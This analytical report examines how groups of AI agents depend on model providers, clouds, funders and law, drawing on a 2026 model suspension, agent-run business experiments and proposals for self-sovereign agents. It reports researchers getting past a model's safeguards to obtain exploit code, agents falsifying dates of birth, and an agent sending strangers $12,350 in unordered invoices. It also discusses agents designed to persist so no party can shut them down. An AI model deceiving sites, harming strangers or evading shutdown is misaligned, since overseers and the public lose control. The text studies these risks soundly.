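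The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that the order resulted from Amazon researchers finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They asked the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on June 30.

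Access came back in stages. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on June 26. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, but at first only through Anthropic's own products. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services had to wait longer.

Three features of this case matter for anyone who runs a group of agents:

- **The party that withheld the models was not the one the customers had a contract with.** Anthropic had every reason to keep selling. A customer who asked only whether Anthropic was likely to cut it off would have missed the risk.
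- **A second route to the same model was no protection.** A group that could reach Fable 5 both directly and through Amazon's cloud lost both routes.
- **The suspension reached far more people than the order.** American customers lost access because nobody could separate them from foreign ones quickly enough.

A group could have moved to one of Anthropic's older models, which the suspension didn't cover, or to another company's model. How much work it lost would have depended on whether the operator had tested the replacement beforehand. A second American provider would have helped this time, but the same government could restrict both providers.

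The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. It advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. A company with such controls might be able to preserve access for part of its workforce under a similar order.

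### Cut-offs, retirements and outages

Providers also withhold models for commercial reasons. In June 2025, the chief executive of Windsurf, which sells an AI coding tool, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time. Windsurf turned to other companies that host the same models and warned its users of possible shortages. Having a second route to the models helped in this case because the restriction applied only to Windsurf's direct access.

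Retiring a model, as with Claude Sonnet 3.7, permanently affects all its customers, but providers usually announce it in advance. Arbel and colleagues mention that Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models. However, a group can use a preserved model only if somebody runs it and gives the group access.

An outage interrupts a service without the supplier deciding to withhold it. On October 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud region in Northern Virginia disrupted many unrelated services for much of the day, including the messaging app Signal and the AI search engine Perplexity. Outages are usually much shorter than the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable, but they come without warning and can hit several suppliers at once.

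### Why two suppliers can fail together

Suppose a group can use either of two model providers, and each is down 2% of the time, or about 175 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time, or about 3.5 hours a year, so having a second provider seems to remove almost all the downtime.

Suppose that both providers rent machines from the same cloud company, and that its failures cause half of each provider's downtime. The two are then down together at least 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, which is at least 25 times as much as the first calculation suggested. Each provider's own record looks no worse than before, because each is still down 2% of the time.

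In general, if each provider is down a share d of the time and a common failure accounts for a share c of the time, both are down for a share

c + (d − c)² ÷ (1 − c)

The first term covers failures of the shared cloud, and the second covers times when the cloud works but both providers fail separately. With d = 0.02 and c = 0.01, the result is 1.01%. A third provider on the same cloud could reduce only the second term, which is already about 0.01%. Moving one of the two providers to a different cloud would help far more.

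A common cause can also be non-technical. Two accounts may rely on the same payment card, and two providers may be subject to the same government. The June 12 order was a common cause that affected every route to Fable 5.

Sharing a cloud can also reduce downtime, which helps explain why operators do it. If a group needs eight resources at once, each down 0.5% of the time and failing independently, at least one is down 1 − 0.995⁸ = 3.9% of the time. If all eight run on the same cloud and fail only when it does, the group is down 0.5% of the time. It may therefore make sense to keep everything the group needs at once on one cloud, and a complete backup on another. The first cloud company still gains power over the group, because it can withhold eight resources instead of one.

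### Can the law use computing power as a lever?

Arbel and colleagues think that agents' need for resources could help the law to govern them. Agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear, so there may be no fixed individual for a court to punish. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent that pursues a goal needs resources, whatever the goal is.
2. Computing power is a hard constraint, because an agent can't run without it. More of it lets an agent run more copies and reason for longer.
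3. Whoever controls an agent's resources can therefore influence what it does. The agent doesn't have to fear anything or value its own existence. It only has to recognise that it can't achieve its goal without resources.
4. The law should make agents hold resources through a registered company, called an A-corp, which people own and agents run. If a court can take an A-corp's money, its agents have a reason to avoid breaking the law.

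Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent without an A-corp would have trouble buying computing power because sellers would prefer a customer they can sue. They compare stolen model weights that nobody runs to DNA in a test tube.

The second step is hard to dispute, but the third needs more support. In Emerson's terms, the argument shows that agents greatly need computing power, but not that they lack alternatives. Suppose 20 companies sell it, and each has a 95% chance of refusing an unregistered agent. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 refuse is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves the agent a 64% chance of finding the one seller it needs. The agent could also use somebody else's machine without permission, as criminals already do to mine cryptocurrency.

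Arbel and colleagues acknowledge much of this problem, including that some sellers would knowingly deal with unregistered agents and others would prefer not to ask whether an agent is registered. The researchers therefore want laws that require agents to present credentials and sellers to check them, with severe penalties for both, and they expect that countries will eventually have to coordinate. Withholding computing power is a reliable way to control agents only if these rules work, so the argument can't assume legal control over computing power when establishing it is a large part of the task.

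It should be easier to deny computing power to large groups than to small ones. A small open model runs on an ordinary laptop, and no government could monitor every laptop. Thousands of agents running on a leading model need specialised hardware that relatively few companies own. A law that denied computing power to illicit groups might therefore limit their size, even if it couldn't stop a few agents from running.

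A fine can take no more than an A-corp owns, so it may be too small to deter rule-breaking. Suppose an A-corp could gain $100,000 by breaking a rule and has a one in five chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $500,000 for breaking the rule to lose money on average. If the A-corp owns only $200,000, its expected loss is at most $40,000. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, which normally protects the owners' other property. But courts could hold owners personally responsible if they had given the A-corp too little money, which would put pressure on the owners rather than the agents.

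The June withdrawal provides some evidence for both sides. A government order quickly cut off two models around the world, which shows that access to a closed model can be denied. The order worked because one company controlled the models and obeyed. It would have had little effect on an open model that people had already downloaded. The order also cut off many customers it wasn't aimed at, which supports the case for better identification, although a register of A-corps would have helped only if it included the owners' nationality.

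### When agents compete for a scarce resource

A supplier can also provide too little of a resource for every agent to use it at once. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested whether more sophisticated agents cope better with such a shortage. Seven agents shared a resource with room for between one and six of them at a time. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back, and if too many tried, it was overloaded. The agents couldn't exchange messages, so they were not a group in the sense used here, but members of a group can face the same problem when they share a limited number of machines or requests.

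The agents used small, old language models with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model read the number of attempts to use the resource in recent rounds and predicted the number in the next round. Software turned the prediction into a probability that there would be room. Some agents tended to follow this forecast and others to do the opposite. An agent scored +1 for using the resource when there was room or for staying away when there wasn't, and −1 otherwise.

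Johnson compared five populations. The simplest agents each tried to use the resource with probability C/N, where C is the number of agents the resource can serve and N is the total number of agents. Agents in the second population had identical models and learned from their scores. Those in the third had different models but didn't learn, and those in the fourth had different models and did learn. In the fifth, agents could also sense and join factions of agents that behaved like them. Johnson ran the last three populations 20 times at each capacity, for 500 rounds each time.

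When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, the coin-tossers caused the fewest overloads and the identical agents that learned caused the most. When it could serve more than about half, the two most sophisticated populations did best and caused almost no overloads. In Johnson's example of seven electric cars, all the cars should run the same simple software if there are two charging stations, but different models that learn work better if there are five.

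Agents who act alike cause large swings in demand. Johnson measures the possible swing by squaring the size of each bloc and adding the results. Seven agents that all move together give 7² = 49, while two factions of three and one loner give 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. This smaller swing explains why factions reduced overloads when the resource was scarce, by about 12 percentage points with a capacity of two. But a faction of three still overloads a resource that can serve only two. Once capacity exceeds the size of the factions, a faction can no longer overload the resource by itself, and agents without factions do better.

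When the resource had room for only one agent, the population with factions overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. Agents deciding by coin toss would overload it in about 26%. Johnson reports that agents that followed their forecasts still profited, winning 84.2% of the time. But an agent could win by using the resource only in the 8.5% of rounds without an overload. In at least 76% of rounds, these agents must have won by correctly predicting an overload and staying away, so they seldom got the resource.

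The comparison also favours the coin-tossers, because their probability was based on the resource's true capacity, which the other agents didn't know. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) partly addresses this problem and the small size of the earlier models. Mori and Johnson gave commercial models a similar game with three or four agents and told them the capacity. Larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8%. Coin-tossing would overload it in 25.9% of rounds with three agents and one place, and in 31.25% with four agents and two places. The runs with larger and smaller models also differed in other ways, so size alone may not explain the gap between them.

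The results probably differed from coin-tossing partly because each agent was told to maximise its own score, not to prevent overloads. If three agents compete for one place and all choose at random with the same probability, 50% is the only probability at which none can do better by changing its choice. The resource is then overloaded half the time. The smaller models did only slightly worse than this, although the figure covers just one version of the game. The larger models' result is harder to explain this way. Mori and Johnson suggest that agents with similar reasoning draw the same conclusion from the same history and so act together.

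How to prevent such overloads depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments without a central authority. A single operator can put all requests in a queue, and several organisations can agree on a quota for each. On the open internet nobody can impose a queue or quotas on every agent, but agents can avoid all returning at once by waiting a random time before they try again, as devices on computer networks have done for decades.

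## Can a group reduce its dependence by supplying itself?

A group that earns money needs less from its funders, and a group that runs on its operator's own machines can do without a model provider. In each case the group depends less on one outside source, but other dependencies remain and new ones appear.

| Route | Dependence that falls | Dependence that remains | Dependence that appears |
|---|---|---|---|
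| Earning money | On the operator's or an investor's funds | On models, computing power and accounts | On customers, advertisers and payment companies |
| Being able to switch | On any one supplier | On whatever the suppliers share, such as a cloud company or a government | On the software that connects the group to all of them |
| Running an open model on the operator's hardware | On the model provider and cloud company | On electricity, networks and accounts | On chip sellers, maintenance staff and the developers of the next open model |

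### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, study the extreme case of the first route. A self-sovereign agent, as they define it, is a lasting AI system that obtains the resources it needs to keep running, and that plans and acts online without continuing human involvement. It has four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it works without real-time human oversight.
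- **Resource autonomy:** it obtains and spends enough money, computing power and services to do without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can continue on other infrastructure, so no single party can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its methods or tools when conditions change.

The definition applies to groups as well as single agents. Qu and colleagues treat self-sovereignty as a matter of degree. They accept that no system has all four properties yet, but think one could in the near term.

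Resource autonomy requires the system to break even over some period, such as a month:

expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

Suppose a group sells market reports for $30 each. Each report costs $15 in model use, another $2 in model use for failed attempts, $3 in tools and $1 in payment fees. A server costs $400 a month however many reports the group sells. With 100 sales a month, the group takes in $3,000, spends $2,500 and keeps $500.

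Each report contributes $9 towards the server, so the group needs 45 sales a month to break even. If sales fall to 20, it loses $220 a month, and savings of $2,100 run out in the tenth month. If sales stay the same but the price of model use rises by 50%, each report costs $29.50 to produce. The group then loses $350 a month and runs out of money after six months. If the price rises by more than about 53%, each report costs more than it earns, and selling more increases the loss. Once the savings are gone, the group stops, even if its notes and accounts are intact.

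Qu and colleagues respond to the objection that breaking even is too hard by noting that an agent could be profitable in one narrow field, or only some of the time. They also expect falling costs to help. That is plausible, but rivals can use the cheaper model too, and competition may then lower the price of a report.

### What agents have earned

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real businesses, ran the best recent experiment on this question, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three leading models each started five businesses, and all 15 lost money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business began with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and the ability to create sub-agents.

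| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The businesses lost $2,742 in total. They spent about $3,570 and earned back $826, less than a quarter of what they spent. These figures leave out the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first mainly because it spent little.

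Claude Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same prices and no extra costs, it would have taken in about $1,640 and spent about $1,710, a small loss even without counting the cost of the model. However, 77 hours is very little time for a new business to recover its starting costs.

Model use can cost more than everything else. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents with $300 each had 72 hours to make as much money as they could. No customer paid them anything. Together they spent $360 of their capital, while their model use cost about $2,800, or $400 per agent. If the agents had paid for their own model use, the average agent would have run out of money after about 54 hours, even without buying anything else. Most of the agents chose to sleep for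 much of the time, which kept the bill down.

Longer trials with physical shops have lost money too. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs' shops and cafés use a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customers and deliveries, so they are run by groups of agents, although people do the physical work. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the San Francisco shop was down $62,000 after four months. Rent of $7,500 a month accounts for up to $30,000 of that.

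*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Andon Labs' AI-run café in Stockholm took $5,700 in sales in roughly its first month and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. After two months it had lost about $30,000, according to a Russian press report, Коммерсантъ's *ИИ-агенты пробуют себя в бизнесе*. The agent noticed the low balance and stopped restocking, which left the café with nothing to sell.

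The most encouraging real-world result is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude models ran small shops in the company's offices. The first version lost money. In the second, which had newer models, better tools and fixed procedures for checking prices, loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The second version also used a group of agents, with a shopkeeper, a merchandise designer and a chief executive. The designer helped, but the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite the chief executive. People still approved purchases, stocked the shelves and got the agents out of bad deals. Anthropic doesn't report what the models cost to run, so the shops may not have met the break-even condition.

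Agents do far better in simulated businesses. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran a coffee roaster for 90 simulated days and made $15,925, while its model use cost $42 in real money. GPT-6 Astra made $14,369, and its model use cost $116. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into $15,515 over a simulated year. These tests are useful for comparing models, but they can't show that an agent would pay for itself, because the designers decide the number of customers and what they will pay. Agents in the real experiments were worst at finding customers.

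There is less evidence on trading. Qu and colleagues cite several systems that trade shares or cryptocurrency but give no profits after costs.

### Switching among suppliers

A group that can switch providers doesn't have to accept a large price rise. In the report-writing example, the group spends $1,700 a month on model use, including failed attempts, and would spend $2,550 after the 50% rise. Suppose a second provider charges $1,870, which is 10% more than the old price, and moving costs $2,000 once. Switching saves $680 a month, so it pays for itself in three months, and the group is profitable again. The group may benefit from the second provider even without switching, because the first may never raise its price if it believes the group would leave and knows the savings would cover the move.

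*COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) tested software that lets an agent compare the cost of doing part of a task itself with the cost of paying another agent, including delays, data transfer and risk. Simulations suggested a saving of 41.8%. On 240 real tasks, the saving was 20.3%, and it dropped to 1.9% when the software stopped occasionally trying suppliers at random. An operator who wants a real alternative therefore has to keep testing it, which costs money. The experiment measured savings in normal operation but did not test whether work would continue after a supplier withdrew.

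Switching suppliers doesn't help when the same cause affects all of them, such as a government order or the failure of a cloud they share. Bhatt and colleagues note that a few large companies dominate cloud computing, which makes it more likely that suppliers share a cloud.

### Running an open model

An operator who has downloaded an open model can keep using the same version for as long as the hardware works. The main drawback is lower quality. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. Its earlier estimate was three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap higher for some skills, at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

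Such lags may understate the practical difference between open and closed models. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation of an online shop, the closed GPT-5.6 Sol finished with average assets of ¥1,431,000, compared with ¥416,000 for the open Qwen3.8-Max-Preview. But the closed models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each went bankrupt in two of five runs, while the open models Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 never did.

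Smaller open models can be much worse. *KiranaBench* (2026) put several in charge of a simulated neighbourhood shop for 30 days. A simple scripted shopkeeper earned 103,434 rupees, while the best model, Qwen3.8, averaged 13,683. Two models lost more than a shop with no manager, because they kept ordering goods they couldn't sell.

A group that runs its own model also has to pay for hardware. Bhatt and colleagues calculate that a model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights) needs 140 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone, at the common precision of two bytes per parameter. At the same precision, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 5,600 gigabytes. Lower precision reduces this, but the strongest open models still need far more memory than an ordinary computer has.

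Owning hardware also changes which shocks are dangerous. Suppose the report-writing group replaces its model provider and its server with machines that cost $2,000 a month, including electricity and repairs. Each report now contributes $26, so with 100 sales a month the group keeps $600 instead of $500. A rise in the price of model use no longer affects it. But the group now needs 77 sales a month to break even instead of 45, so it loses money if a quarter of its customers leave because the new model is weaker.

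The operator still depends on developers for better models. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight developers to face funding difficulties first, possibly before the end of 2026. The downloaded model would keep working, but it would fall behind if nobody released a successor.

### Why money is not independence

A group with plenty of money still needs three things before it can buy anything.

The first is a willing seller. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers could not buy access to Fable 5 at any price. Money helps in such a case only if someone else sells a good enough substitute.

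The group also needs a way to send and receive payments. A bank can freeze an account, and a card company can refuse a transaction. A cryptocurrency wallet lets software hold money without a bank, but the customer and the seller must both be willing to use cryptocurrency.

Finally, somebody has to hold the accounts and sign the contracts. Andon Labs' founders signed the lease for the San Francisco shop and funded its account. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date of birth. Gemini 4 Neon twice made up a date of birth, which gives a website a good reason to close the account.

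Qu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that earns enough to cover its costs still depends on a particular host or on an account tied to somebody's identity, and that shutting down the host can stop the agent however much money it has. Earning money can even make an agent depend on more suppliers. All 12 sales in Andon Labs' experiment came through Google Ads, so Google could have ended the businesses' revenue by closing their advertising accounts.

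### Proposals for an agent economy

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes removing the human account holder by letting agents identify themselves, own assets and trade through a blockchain, a shared record that no single company keeps. An agent that hires another to do a computation would deposit the payment in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that releases the money when it receives mathematical proof that the work is correct. Xu also argues that such a system could handle payments too small for cards, whose minimum fee of about $0.30 is 300 times the price of a service that costs a tenth of a cent.

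This is a design, and Xu reports no agents that support themselves this way. Existing systems are much more limited. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, where agents compete and evolve. They note that most such projects are fragile because they rely on one source of income, usually issuing novelty cryptocurrencies.

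Even if Xu's design worked, it would replace only some suppliers. The agents would rent computing power from people who register their machines on the blockchain, and those people could still refuse, or the law could forbid them to sell. A smart contract can check a computation, but it needs a trusted source of information to confirm that a bakery delivered the bread, and that source is another party the group depends on.

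### Is lower dependence desirable?

Operators have good reasons to reduce a group's dependence on outside suppliers. Qu and colleagues list account suspensions, usage limits and policy changes among the risks an agent's developer faces, and they argue that depending less on any one platform would make returns steadier. A credible alternative also improves an operator's bargaining position, as in the switching example. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that users can adapt open models to their own needs.

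People concerned with safety see the same dependence as a way to stop a system that does harm. In the experiment by Bottleneck Labs, an agent running on Qwen 3.8 reached the limits on its email accounts and then sent strangers 50 invoices, worth $12,350 in total, for work they hadn't ordered. After recipients complained, Bottleneck Labs halted the agent and cancelled the invoices, which it could do because it controlled the computer and the accounts. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent that has to pay for its own operation may drift towards illegal work if that pays better. Semafor also reports a concern that users can remove the safeguards from open models.

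The two sides disagree less about an operator's own ability to stop a group. A company can use two model providers and keep an open model in reserve while still being able to shut down every agent itself. This protects the company against its suppliers but weakens everyone else's control, since a provider that discovers misuse can no longer stop the work by closing the account. Whether that is acceptable depends on how far one trusts operators to notice harm and act on it, and on how often outsiders would use their power badly. The customers who lost Fable 5 might argue that outsiders did so in that case.

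Qu and colleagues suggest that courts could freeze a self-sovereign agent's funds and hold liable the people who enabled or profited from its deployment. Freezing the funds would quickly stop a group that rents its computing power by the hour, but it would do much less against a group whose operator has already bought the machines. There, the law would have to act on the operator.
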